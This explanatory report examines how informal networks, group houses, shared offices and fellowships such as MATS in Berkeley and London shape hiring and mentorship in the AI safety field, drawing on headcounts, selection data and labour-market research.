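# How social life in the Bay Area and London affects who gets to work on AI safety

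## What are the AI safety hubs, and what is informal gatekeeping?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, especially harm that very capable systems might do if people misuse or lose control of them. The technical side includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluations (testing a model for dangerous abilities) and alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended). The rest is governance, policy and advocacy. Much of this work happens in a few hubs, which are cities or districts where many AI safety organisations and their staff are concentrated. The main hubs are London and, in California's Bay Area, Berkeley and San Francisco. Colleagues there often share houses, offices, parties and friends, so social life may affect who gets a job, a mentor or a grant.

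### How many people, and where

The latest systematic headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, of whom roughly 600 did technical work. The same author's figure for 2022 was 400. The author listed every organisation they could find (about 120), looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and then made what they call "an intuitive guess".

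The total is probably too low. One reader noticed that the author's figures for past years had risen since the 2022 version, and inferred that the true current figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. That inference is less reliable than it looks, because part of the increase comes from a change of model. The new model applies each organisation's current staff count to every year since its founding, so it lists Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010.

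The figures for AI companies are a better reason to doubt the 2025 list, which has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on safety at such companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat, a website that relays her column, gives her count as about 373 people at four companies, including about 200 at OpenAI. The gap presumably reflects both growth and a looser definition of safety work. A fair guess for the whole field at the end of 2026 is 1,500 to 3,000 people. In a field of that size, a well-connected person can know a good share of the people who hire.

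Published research has spread much further. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers accepted at a set of AI conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4% of all accepted papers that year. With several authors per paper, many of these researchers cannot be among the 600. University researchers can evidently publish on AI safety without going to Berkeley. The hubs matter more for getting grants, jobs at dedicated organisations and places on the paid training programmes.

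Berkeley's main organisations are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Redwood Research, the evaluation group METR and the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The city also has shared offices and an events venue, Lighthaven. San Francisco has Anthropic, OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety and Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. London has Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the government's AI Security Institute, whose technical staff of 50 is the largest of any organisation on the 2025 list.

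That list does not record where anyone works, so the evidence for geographic concentration comes from office addresses and reporting. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers living and working in the same few buildings. Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Governance work is less concentrated because policy staff need to be near the governments they advise. Brussels has the European AI Office, with an estimated 50 people working on the subject, and Washington has its own think tanks.

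### How the Bay Area became a hub

The two organisations that did most to start the Bay Area hub came from elsewhere. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its move from the Atlanta area to 2 February 2005. Ruby's 2020 wiki entry, *The SF Bay Area*, quotes the institute's reason at the time, which was that in Silicon Valley it could keep in better contact with donors and find staff and collaborators. In the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel matched gifts to the institute up to $100,000, and he remained an important funder until 2015.

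GiveWell, a charity evaluator, moved to the Bay Area from New York. In 2011 it had met Good Ventures, the new foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, explained that the two teams meant to act as one, with a shared list of priorities and a shared process for funding requests. They were also trying out joint screening of new staff, so that both might interview someone who had applied to either. This close coordination was the only reason he spelled out for leaving New York. GiveWell (2013) announced that it had completed the move in February 2013 and was sharing office space with Good Ventures.

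GiveWell mostly assessed global health charities at the time, and none of this was about AI. But a side project, GiveWell Labs, grew into Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. According to Transformer, it has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024.

ES and Vaidehi's (2022) newcomers' guide to Berkeley originally attributed the hub to "founders' effects", meaning that important organisations had started there. A reader objected that MIRI and GiveWell had both started elsewhere and moved to be near their funders, and proposed "funders' effects" instead. The guide now mentions both explanations. Another commenter argued that Google, OpenAI, Meta, Stanford and Berkeley make the region probably the world's top place for building AI, so anyone deciding where to start a safety organisation would have good reason to choose it.

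Donors are the more likely explanation for the early moves, since OpenAI did not exist until 2015. The companies better explain why the hub kept growing. For instance, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Not every organisation that moved to the Bay Area stayed. The careers charity 80,000 Hours moved its team there in 2016 and 2017, after waiting until April 2017 for the last visas, and left for the UK in 2019.

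### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. It got its name in 2011, and its founders included Oxford philosophers. Many of its early donors gave to cheap health measures such as malaria nets. Some members came to think that advanced AI might kill or disempower everyone, and they put money and careers into the problem when few others would. According to Transformer, EA makes up a small part of global health work but dominates AI safety, partly because it arrived early. EA-aligned donors also fund much of the training for AI safety work, including MATS, the best-known fellowship, which pairs newcomers with a mentor for a fixed term.

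Association with EA has recently become a liability. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that senior figures in the Trump administration targeted EA in September 2026. They accused it of promoting AI "doom", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Critics of the AI industry have also attacked EA, but for being too close to the industry. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that other people should take the lead.

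Some prominent people now distance themselves from effective altruism. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is reputed to have been a key figure in the movement's early days but denies any link today. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, defends the movement from inside and says that many members, even in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill us all. The label has become a poor guide to the network, because people can stop using it while keeping their friends there. A careers survey that asks "are you an effective altruist?" in 2026 will probably miss ties that it would have caught five years earlier.

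The rationalist community is the social and intellectual scene that grew around LessWrong, a website that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for discussion of reasoning, bias and AI. Timelines quotes MIRI's account of 2009, which calls LessWrong a key venue for recruitment and says that many of the institute's visiting fellows had first heard of MIRI there. The community has no clear boundary, and some people at its edges prefer the term "rationalist-adjacent". In 2022, ES and Vaidehi wrote that EA and the rationalist community overlapped far more in Berkeley than in any other EA community, and that San Francisco was somewhat less rationalist and less focused on AI than Berkeley.

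### Informal gatekeeping and its four channels

Informal gatekeeping means unwritten social practices that affect who gets an opportunity, whether or not anyone intends them to. A degree requirement, by contrast, is a formal gate, which anyone can read and complain about. Suppose a research lead mentions over dinner that her team will hire next month, and two of the guests start preparing that night. They now have an advantage over applicants who weren't there, though nobody meant to shut anyone out. The term is not meant as a criticism, and some of the practices it covers may be sensible ways to choose people.

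Social life can affect a career through information, trust, learning and belonging. These are best considered separately because solving a problem with one may not help with another.

Information is the easiest to picture, and includes who is hiring, which grant round is about to open, and which programmes take career changers. Public lists can provide much of this. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people with no referral, warns that application windows are short and that many winter programmes had closed by October. Someone who hears about a round a month late can miss it.

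Advertising a job does not help applicants if nobody the employer trusts can vouch for them. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for his research team Dovetail, told Transformer that he has to start from nothing with a stranger, whereas with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". Most informal gatekeeping probably happens because people save effort in this way. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS Research proposed measures including standardised evaluations by mentors, which could let an employer weigh a mentor's opinion without knowing the mentor.

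Learning is harder to classify. Some argue that time around experienced researchers teaches newcomers judgement they would not get from papers, such as which problems deserve a year's work. Ruby's entry includes an old remark that conversation at workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, was far more advanced than anything on the public blogs. If they are right, a newcomer in Berkeley becomes a better researcher than an equally gifted one elsewhere, and an employer who prefers the Berkeley candidate is choosing on merit. Any unfairness comes earlier, because not everyone can afford to spend time in Berkeley.

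Finally, belonging is about whether a person wants to stay after arriving. The same entry quotes a 2017 account of the Bay Area community's solstice celebration. Its theme was that people kept coming because they were promised community, but found a tiny number of well-connected people whom everyone was trying to see. A contributor in 2018 took the opposite view, calling moving there one of the best things a person could do about existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster), because of the jobs and the hundreds of like-minded people. Both accounts date from when the scene was much smaller, and both could have been true for different people.

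### Why selection makes gatekeeping hard to prove

In 2017 CFAR studied its participants' outcomes and found that having moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors that a participant's expected impact had increased. The move may have created opportunities, or the people most determined and able to work on AI risk may have been the ones who moved. If the assessors counted a job at a Bay Area organisation as impact, the result is also partly true by definition.

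Suppose 100 people move to Berkeley and 30 of them find AI safety jobs within a year, while only 10 of 100 people who stay at home do. If 25 of the movers would have found such a job from anywhere, then moving produced only five of the 20 extra jobs. The other 15 reflect who chose to move, which is the selection problem. Even the five are ambiguous, because the people who got them may have become better candidates by learning more in Berkeley.

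Good evidence of informal gatekeeping would compare people who differ in little except their connections. An employer could take applicants with equal scores on an anonymous work test (a sample task) and check whether those recommended by a trusted colleague get further. If they do, the recommendations may still reflect something the test missed, such as reliability, so the employer would also have to track how well its hires do the job. If the recommended hires do no better than others with the same score, the recommendations gave them access without giving the employer useful information.

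Chance events can also help show how access to a hub or fellowship affects a career. A visa refusal that has nothing to do with ability keeps a good candidate out of a hub, and a fellowship's cut-off separates people just above the line from near-equals just below it. The pandemic is harder to use because the many people who left the Bay Area chose to go, so leaving may not explain how their careers went afterwards.

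Social ties within the field are much weaker evidence of gatekeeping. Transformer says it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, coworkers and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. But friendships often start after the job does, and the same article acknowledges that a tight network is unsurprising in a field that worked almost alone for close to a decade. Testimony like Altair's is better evidence because it shows a mechanism at work, though not how often it changes who gets the place.

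Some of the people who matter most to this question are also missing from the data. Someone who never heard of a programme won't appear in its application records, and someone who went home after a lonely year in Berkeley is unlikely to answer a survey of AI safety staff. Most samples will therefore over-represent people who did well in the hubs.

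## How much do hiring and mentorship depend on knowing someone?

A software engineer in Warsaw might finish an online course on AI risk and want to work on it without ever having met anyone who does. She can answer job advertisements or try to get to know potential employers.

### The open route

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, lists many AI safety jobs on its job board. Applicants who get past the written form take a work test, a timed and often paid sample of the job, and then have several interviews. Some employers finish with a work trial, in which the candidate does the actual job for days or weeks. Even an open round can end with a judgement about whether people like the candidate. One organisation flew its last two candidates to the office for a week, partly to see how they got on with the staff.

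Advertising a position also attracts many applicants. In *On failing to get EA jobs*, an account from 2024 or slightly earlier, an anonymous applicant reports hearing that Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI could take only 20 of 600 people. The applicant had mostly failed in the first round, then received about nine more rejections before getting three acceptances. This is one person's account, but it shows that a stranger can get in through open applications, even if the process takes time and hurts morale.

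There may be few junior jobs to apply for. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About four of these (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The early-career share was similar on Anthropic's job board.

The count probably misses some roles open to beginners. A role counted as junior only if its title included a word like "intern" or "fellow", or if the description asked for two years' experience or less. About half of the 69 roles gave no clear sign of their level, and some of those employers would surely take a strong beginner. The count also covers only a single day and only organisations whose hiring systems publish a machine-readable feed.

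### The closed route

In a closed hiring round, the employer asks people it trusts for names and considers a handful of candidates, without advertising the job. Other ways into the field are closed in a looser sense. The engineer might meet a research manager at a conference, get a two-week contract to fix some code, and do it well enough that the manager finds the money to keep her. She might volunteer for an organisation until it starts paying her. She could also get a grant for her own project, usually after working on it unpaid to show it is viable.

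Nobody knows how many people get in these ways, and the available figures are guesses. In 2025 a field-builder who had talked to dozens of professionals trying to switch into AI safety guessed that as many as 30 to 50% of paid roles might bypass open hiring rounds. A commenter replied with an estimate that more than 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior hires happen without a public posting. The two guesses are compatible if between a sixth and a half of all hires are senior, but the commenter had just read the first guess, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

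The 30 to 50% also includes people who raised money for their own projects. They did not take a job that a stranger might have had, so the share of ordinary vacancies that outsiders never see is probably lower. Nor would a figure in this range make AI safety unusual. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Getting a Job* (1974), surveyed professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb and found that 56% had got their job through a personal contact. (His measure is a bit different, because a friend can also tell you about a job that is in the newspaper.)

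Connections probably matter most for generalists, meaning people who run operations, programmes and events. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field published about hiring over three years, describes openings that attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom satisfy the employer. Researchers can prove themselves in a fellowship, but generalists have less access to fellowships because most select for research skill. The review therefore concludes that personal connections are a generalist's most promising way into the field. Its author had been involved in AI safety for only four months and based this conclusion partly on anecdotes, but the reasoning is plausible.

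Headhunters can get candidates the employer doesn't know into hiring rounds that were never advertised. 80,000 Hours (2026) has a database of more than 16,000 candidates, which an AI system searches before a human headhunter refines the list. In one recent quarter, 80,000 Hours ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. Since 2025 it has helped place just over 40 people, not necessarily all in AI safety, so the great majority of its searches have not yet led to a placement.

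### Why employers want an endorsement

The fullest account of what employers look for comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS did in the last quarter of 2025. He spoke mostly to founders, hiring managers and team or programme leads, and to more people in technical work than in governance.

Their reasoning starts from a shortage of supervisors. There are few senior researchers, and each can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse. So even an organisation with money to spare can't take on people who need much help, and looks for those who can work alone almost at once. A weak hire does harm by using up scarce supervision. The best evidence that someone can work alone is having worked with them, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose standards the employer knows. An employer learns far more from either than from credentials, interviews or even publications.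 An ordinary academic reference helps little because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

MATS calls this a synthesis of interview impressions and doesn't count how many interviewees held each view. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since a trusted endorsement is much of what its fellows hope to gain. Still, there is some independent reason to believe in the shortage. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, discussed it in January 2026 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that he believed one person there had 18 direct reports. He advised candidates to have good work to show, strong technical skills and references from trusted people, without which "it's just very hard to get ahead".

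Hiring also faces limits other than the shortage. Some of the larger organisations Teichman spoke to had room for more staff, but their own bureaucracy kept them from adding positions. For jobs that put safety research into products, AI companies mostly transfer engineers from other teams, which shuts out outsiders, even well-connected ones.

A shortage of supervisors explains why employers are selective, but not why they rely on endorsements, since they could set a harder test instead. Relying on endorsements is justified only if colleagues' opinions contain information about candidates that tests miss. MATS has the best data in the field on whether they do.

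### How MATS chooses its fellows

For someone like the engineer, a fellowship is the main way to earn an endorsement from a researcher employers trust. The MATS fellowship runs for about 12 weeks in Berkeley and London, with a stipend and housing, and some fellows join remotely. In 2026, MATS reported on its website that it had trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021.

The pilot took no open applications, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution. About five people took part, including Kidd, all nominated by an online AI safety course.

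The open version has become very competitive. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, in summer 2024, and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026, which is growth of about 37% a year. Kidd gives a range of 40 to 70% a year, or about three to five times over three years. Transformer's figure of roughly 20 times in three years is hard to reconcile with either. Kidd put the acceptance rate at about 15% in an undated comment, and it has since fallen to less than half of that.

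MATS has also changed how it selects applicants. Each stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) used to review its own applicants. According to MATS (2026), an unsigned May 2026 analysis of the programme's selection data, MATS centralised part of the review for the winter 2025–26 cohort, then moved to a central process for summer 2026. In that process, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short, and language-model graders then scored the rest against written criteria. For empirical research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%.

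Mentors then used work tests and interviews to draw up ranked lists. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, 804 reached the mentors, 519 got as far as a work test, an interview or a similar step, 189 made it onto a ranked list, and 126 (5.7% of applicants) received offers. The central review removed more people, but mentors still turned down about three-quarters of the applicants who reached them.

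MATS (2026) told applicants in January that they should expect reference checks during the application process and that the other steps would depend on the mentor. Referees fill in a form with MATS's own questions instead of writing a letter, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. MATS does not require previous experience in AI safety.

### What an insider's reference is worth

Applicants for summer 2026 could name two referees. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how applicants fared according to where their referees worked. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of everyone else. They ranked 11.3% of applicants with a referee in academic AI or machine learning, and 4.4% of those with a referee in an unrelated industry.

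Some of this gap must reflect merit, because the usual way to get an AI safety referee is to do good AI safety work. Some also comes from how MATS collected the data, since many people who dropped out early had never named a referee. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the mentors, having an insider as referee hardly predicted who was ranked, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. An insider's name helps, but 140 of the 189 ranked applicants had no referee from an AI safety organisation.

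Applicants with insider references had an advantage, but there is no sign that mentors let them in on weaker merits. If mentors had, those applicants should have done worse than other fellows once the programme started. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from the previous cohort, whom mentors rated out of ten. The 32 with an AI safety referee averaged 7.65, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. The ratings may be a little high for insiders, though, because they include knowledge of AI safety and agreement with its mission.

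In a smaller group of 59 fellows, the central reviewers' scores explained 18% of the variation in ratings, and adding the type of referee explained nothing more. This suggests that a good central review can replace asking whether someone knows an insider. Endorsements may still be informative, because the data include where a referee worked but not what the referee wrote, and an employer who phones a trusted colleague cares about what the colleague says. With so few people, the analysis could also have missed even a moderate effect.

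Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, runs his own selection process for MATS, with a ten-hour research task. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* followed 14 of his trainees whose scores fell below the central cut-off. Eight still ended up on a ranked list, probably Nanda's own in most cases, compared with none of the 892 other applicants for empirical research who missed the cut-off and had no special route. Nanda may have seen ability that the score didn't reflect, or he may have preferred people whose work he already knew. Fourteen people are too few to tell, and the analysis came out before anyone had rated the eight as fellows.

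An applicant's opinions were about as useful as their referees for predicting whether mentors would rank them. The application form asked people to rank risks from AI, and MATS scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* shows that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. How many kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in made almost no difference. An outsider can learn the expected order by reading, but it surely comes more easily to someone who talks to safety researchers every week. So being in a hub may help applicants partly by teaching them the expected views, even if nobody there recommends them.

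### What fellows leave with

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety or security. Kidd has explained that this includes independent researchers who live on grants, so it is not quite a job placement rate. MATS also picks people who were likely to do well anyway. It had 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, and following those who never got a place would be a better way to measure the programme's effect than surveying alumni again.

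Successful people are also more likely to answer the surveys, which skews the results. In early to mid 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46% of the total. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, either in an organisation or independently. The true figure for all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing so, to 90%, if all of them were. The job results are based on even fewer people. Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

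In the 2024 survey, 63% of responding MATS alumni said they had found a research collaborator through the programme and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection that MATS asked about. More of them gave high marks to their peers (82%) than to the mentorship (72%). Yet 39% still wanted job recommendations, so attending MATS had evidently not met that need for everyone.

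A survey in the third quarter of 2025 asked 123 MATS alumni how the programme had helped them. MATS reports that 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Respondents could evidently name more than one. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three together received 75 mentions. The respondents chose to take part, and people can misjudge why they got a job.

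Connections also matter for starting an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says on MATS's website that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without the programme. Co-founders need to know and trust each other, and MATS let several of Apollo's watch one another work before anyone had to commit, which an advertisement probably could not have done. Mentors also influence who stays after the first 12 weeks. About three-quarters of fellows receive a funded extension, which MATS awards based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work.

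A fellowship may become less valuable as more people complete one. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such programmes in 2026. That is roughly twice the whole field's 2025 headcount of 1,100 full-time equivalents, though that figure was probably too low. Some fellows will attend more than one programme and some will leave for other work, but employers will still see many more candidates with a fellowship on their résumé than they can hire. They may well choose among them by asking their mentors.

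### Is it efficient to hire people you know?

Alex Altair gave Transformer the usual defence of network hiring, which is that it saves effort. A commenter on *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* makes a more careful version of the argument, about professional networks rather than friendship. The commenter asks why an employer should pay for a full hiring round when people whose judgement it trusts think highly of a candidate with relevant experience. Another defender argues that open rounds only look meritocratic and often reward skill at writing résumés.

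MATS's data give some support to employers who doubt that an application form and a coding test will find the best person. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a standard coding test that MATS used for three cohorts. Applicants with high scores were much more likely to get in, but among those admitted, scores had essentially no positive relation to mentors' ratings. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examines the application as a whole, which explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Tests always look worse when checked only on people who got in, since anyone admitted with a low score presumably had other strengths.

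Research on other labour markets is fairly favourable to referrals. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) uses personnel records from nine large firms in trucking, call centres and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to be hired, though their measured skills were similar to those of other applicants. Once hired, they were about as productive as other workers on most measures but much less likely to quit. In high technology they also produced more patents. In the two industries where the economists could calculate profit per worker, referred workers were more profitable, mainly because they stayed longer and cost less to recruit.

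In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) ran three field experiments in an online labour market. Referred workers performed better and stayed longer than their résumés would have predicted, so referrals gave employers information that résumés didn't. Referred workers did especially well when they worked directly with the person who had referred them. This is encouraging for employers in AI safety, where small teams are common, although online piecework is very different from research.

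But a referral can only reach people the staff know. For *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (2018), Beaman, Keleher and Magruder asked applicants for a survey job in Malawi to refer others. Men referred few women, even though they could find qualified women when asked to. An employer could be satisfied with every referral it received and still never hear of other good candidates.

The kind of acquaintance also matters. Granovetter argued in 1973 that weak ties, such as former colleagues you rarely see, are more useful for finding work than close friends, because close friends mostly know what you already know. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques, Bojinov and colleagues, 2022) tested this using experiments in which LinkedIn had randomly varied the connections it suggested to more than 20 million people over five years. Weaker ties led to more job moves,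 up to a point. The most useful contacts were people with whom a user shared a moderate number of connections, and weak ties helped more in digital industries than elsewhere.

If this carries over to AI safety, the engineer in Warsaw would gain more from a few dozen people who know her work slightly and know different employers than from a close friend at Anthropic. She could meet them through a fellowship or conference, or reach them by sharing a good project online. However, LinkedIn's experiments measured whether people changed jobs, and a weak tie is useful mainly for hearing about openings. The employers Teichman interviewed want a colleague who can vouch for a candidate's work in detail, which takes a stronger tie.

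Lauren Rivera's research is less favourable to network hiring. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), she interviewed 120 people who hired for elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed recruitment from inside one firm. More than half of these evaluators ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage. They wanted colleagues they would enjoy spending time with, and often took fit to mean shared hobbies, similar experiences and a similar manner, which could outweigh differences in ability.

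AI safety employers also talk about fit, usually as value alignment, meaning that a candidate shares their aims and their view of AI risk. There is a better case for selecting on this than on shared hobbies, because a researcher who thinks catastrophic risk is nonsense will probably choose poor projects at an organisation that exists to reduce it. But an employer can feel that a candidate "gets it" because they agree about AI or because they come from a similar social background. Nobody has published a study that separates these two causes in AI safety hiring.

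A hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group thought the field hired too many insiders and set out to recruit more widely. Candidates did not need to know the in-group's vocabulary, people or events, but they did need to care about impact and to have thought seriously about AI risk and how soon very capable systems might arrive. The manager would accept someone who had never heard the phrase "takeoff speed" but could grasp the idea of AI development suddenly accelerating. The manager warned job seekers that this approach may be rare, and gave no figures on how well the recruits did.

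On balance, the efficiency defence is good for a single employer with one job to fill and little time, but much weaker for the field as a whole. When every organisation prefers candidates whom someone else has already tried out, each saves money, but too few try out strangers. Fellowships exist partly to do this, so it matters a lot that they turn away around 19 applicants in 20.

### Proposed changes to hiring

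The people Teichman interviewed wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation at the end of a fellowship, covering qualities such as research taste (the ability to pick promising problems), speed, communication and independence. The idea is sound, but MATS mentors already score fellows on four dimensions, and MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in those scores. A longer form might mostly record that impression again. The evaluations also wouldn't help people who never got a fellowship.

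Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates as three-month projects do but would produce less research. Others complained that even three months is too short to tell who can work independently and who only does well under close supervision. Both could be right if employers used a short trial to rule people out and a longer one to assess the rest. Either trial would be difficult for someone with a full-time job or children, and one in Berkeley may also require a visa.

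Reusing the selection work that programmes have already done would save effort. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that fellowships tell applicants they narrowly reject how close they came and, with their consent, refer them to similar programmes, which could take them straight to an interview. *New talent is coming to AI safety* makes more ambitious proposals, including joint recruitment by several organisations and a shared roster of candidates who have already qualified. At present, many people just reapply. About 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to its *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

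The best first step seems to be for programmes to tell each other about applicants they narrowly rejected. This takes little effort, and several fellowships already accept fewer people than they have room for. It would also help the engineer in Warsaw, because a strong score from one programme could count in her favour at the next, even if nobody there had met her.

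## What do Berkeley's group houses, parties and shared offices do for a career?

The engineer in Warsaw could also fly to California and try to meet the people who hire. In 2022 some effective altruists in the Bay Area were urging promising newcomers to do this for a summer. Visitors seem to have gained more if they knew someone who could get them into the right houses and offices.

### Houses and parties

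A group house is a shared home whose residents usually belong to the same community and often host its events. ES and Vaidehi wrote in 2022 that people in Berkeley generally lived in houses or flats with three to nine residents. A private room within 15 minutes' walk of downtown cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, and half of a shared bedroom cost $900 to $1,200. Two EA houses, the Lodge and the Burrow, held monthly community dinners. Many other dinners and parties were by invitation, although hosts posted some on a Facebook page.

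A newcomer could start by going to a monthly dinner and hope that it led to invitations. ES and Vaidehi warned that this was difficult for people who arrived knowing nobody. But most of the senior people in Berkeley's EA community worked on AI safety, so a newcomer at an ordinary dinner might well sit next to a future employer.

Housemates learn much more about each other than party guests do. After six months they know whether someone keeps promises and finishes what they start. But they may never have read the person's research, so they can vouch for reliability better than for talent.

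Luck also affects who gets invited. A visitor who interviewed people in Berkeley in early 2023 described a researcher, under the pseudonym Valentine, who ran into an established professional by chance. After a short chat, the professional invited him to an after-hours party at an office. Valentine hadn't known such parties existed. He met several prominent alignment researchers there, and the conversations gave him perspectives that might help his work. He later wondered whether he would have heard of the party otherwise, and thought he should perhaps talk more often to people like the one who invited him.

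This is one person's story, and it does not end with a job or a grant. But it illustrates that public directories cannot list parties whose hosts don't want strangers, even if they list every fellowship.

Some of the socialising is less exclusive. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes an October picnic where people from AI start-ups, big technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups discussed how to prevent an AI catastrophe.

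### The member-only offices of 2022

Two shared offices in downtown Berkeley mattered most in 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, had opened the Lightcone offices in August 2021. About 140 people had access, and around 40 worked there in a given week. Constellation, which Redwood Research ran, mainly hosted organisations. Staff from MIRI and other research groups worked there, as did staff from two major funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. A researcher there could have lunch with people who decided on grants, which helped the researcher but created conflicts of interest.

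ES and Vaidehi left both offices' addresses and the application link out of their guide. They told readers that they could apply but probably wouldn't get in, and that the criteria were "not always legible", so applicants might never learn why they were rejected. Constellation had no application form in July 2022. Members of either office could bring guests, so most newcomers could realistically get in only by knowing a member.

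In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023), who ran Lightcone, published messages to members explaining whom they had let in. Ben Pace favoured people whose work on existential risk the team respected, and people in good standing in the EA world, for instance because many people read their research or a major funder supported them. He kept out anyone he thought many others would find repellent or frightening, and people who had broken important norms, such as by lying. Over the last year, good standing had dominated his choices. This made access partly circular, because a grant helped someone get into the office, where they could meet people who might help them get the next one.

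The team did sometimes favour outsiders. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one of the operators describes regularly trying to welcome people from poorly connected places, such as the first effective altruist from a given country. However, Oliver Habryka gave in to strong social pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people, which he came to think was "probably a terrible mistake". Social ease has little to do with whether someone can do good research.

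Access to the offices was worth a lot. Habryka and Pace put the cost of rent, food and contractors at about $110,000 a month. Staff time brings the total to roughly $1.4 million a year, or $10,000 for each person with access. The benefits also reached people who weren't members. Counting guests and people who came to parties, Habryka and Pace estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices since they opened.

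### The advice to spend a summer in Berkeley

In a 2022 essay, a new community organiser tried to explain why people kept recommending a summer in Berkeley. The organiser had found the advice vague before going, but thought the trip had brought tremendous benefits.

The author compared Berkeley to an EA conference that lasts all year. At real conferences the most impressive people have full calendars, but in Berkeley a newcomer might run into them at an office. Meeting inside an office also helped, because people there would assume the newcomer had passed several filters to get in and would trust them a little from the start.

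That trust is reasonable only if the filters are good. Pace chose people largely for their standing, and Habryka partly for their social ease, so a desk at Lightcone was weak evidence of research ability. People can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a grantmaker trusts a newcomer because the office admitted them, and the office admitted them because a friend recommended them, the grantmaker is relying entirely on the friend's opinion.

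Information was another large benefit. The closer the author got to the hubs, physically and socially, the more fellowships, grants, jobs and retreats they heard about. They also learned how deeply research groups disagreed. The author had planned to work on technical alignment and, without knowing this, could easily have spent a long time on MIRI's research before realising they thought its approach was hopeless.

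People far from Berkeley can learn some of this too. One reader replied that they had mapped the field's main research agendas online during an eight-month attempt at alignment research, and that a widely cited researcher had answered their cold email with a link to book a call. The essay's author guessed that people who stayed at home and talked to others influenced by the Bay Area would get less than half the benefit.

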